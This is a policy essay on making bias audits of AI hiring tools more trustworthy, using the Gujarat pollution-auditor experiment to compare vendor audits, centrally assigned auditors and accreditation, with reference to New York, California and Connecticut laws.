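Nobody seems to have measured how often bias auditors distort their results, but economists have measured this for pollution auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

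About half the factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff revisited some factories to repeat the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors paid by the factories reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

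The case for assigning auditors centrally applies well to hiring tools, because the conflict of interest is the same. However, the experiment changed several things at once, so a city that copied only the random assignment might get a smaller effect.

Bias audits would be harder to repeat than measurements of a chimney's emissions. Anyone with the right equipment can measure the emissions again, but a bias audit uses the employer's records. A second auditor could recalculate the ratios from those records, which would catch impossible ratios and random test data but not an employer that had left out its most biased job. To catch that, the auditor would need to compare the records with the vendor's logs.

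The cut in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to New York. Gujarat's factories faced a legal limit and a regulator that could punish them for exceeding it, so accurate readings gave them a reason to pollute less. Local Law 144 sets no such limit. An accurately reported impact ratio of 0.60 would make the employer's published results more accurate, but the employer would act on it only if it feared a lawsuit or bad publicity.

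### Audits by vendors, assigned auditors and accreditation

Making the vendor responsible for the audit would close the biggest gap in the law. An employer can avoid the audit by giving a score slightly less weight, but a vendor that sells a CV screener would struggle to deny that the product screens CVs. The vendor also holds records from many customers and can spread the cost among them. But it would still choose the auditor and would have a strong incentive to publish one pooled ratio. Requiring separate results by employer and type of job would remove most of the advantage of pooling. The city may not be able to regulate vendors based elsewhere, so a state or national law would work better.

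Central assignment addresses the conflict of interest directly, because each employer or vendor would pay a standard fee to the city, which would pick the auditor. If 100 audits a year cost $20,000 each and the city paid for a full repeat of every tenth one, the fee would rise by only 10%, to $22,000. However, a department without expertise in AI would have to run the scheme. It would also have to set the fee well, because auditors who earn the same for careless and careful work have little reason to be careful unless they think their audit may be repeated.

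Accreditation, in which an official body approves auditors and can revoke that approval, would remove incompetent auditors more reliably than it would remove lenient ones. An accrediting body could forbid random test data and require a standard formula for the impact ratio. But an accredited auditor would still need to please its clients to stay in business. Demanding entry requirements could also leave the market to the few firms that already dominate it.

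California's Senate Bill 813, a proposal along these lines, does little about hiring bias. As first drafted in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have helped developers defend themselves against claims for personal injury or property damage. A rejected applicant's discrimination claim normally involves neither, so certification would have given developers of CV screeners no obvious protection. The bill would also have let developers choose among competing certifiers, which recreates the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied.

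Gerchick and colleagues propose cheaper changes that would make the existing audits more useful. Employers would submit every report to a public collection in a standard, machine-readable format and keep old reports available. Each report would give the tool's version number and the dates of the data. If it also named the underlying language model, builders could start to see whether tools based on one model had consistently lower ratios than tools based on another, although differences in jobs and applicants would still make the comparison less reliable.

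Lawmakers elsewhere may not wait for an improved version of New York's audit requirement. Connecticut borrowed parts of New York's law, but from October 2027 it will require notices to applicants instead of audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). A notice is cheaper than an audit and harder to get wrong, but applicants learn from it only that software is used to assess them, not whether it treats their group worse.
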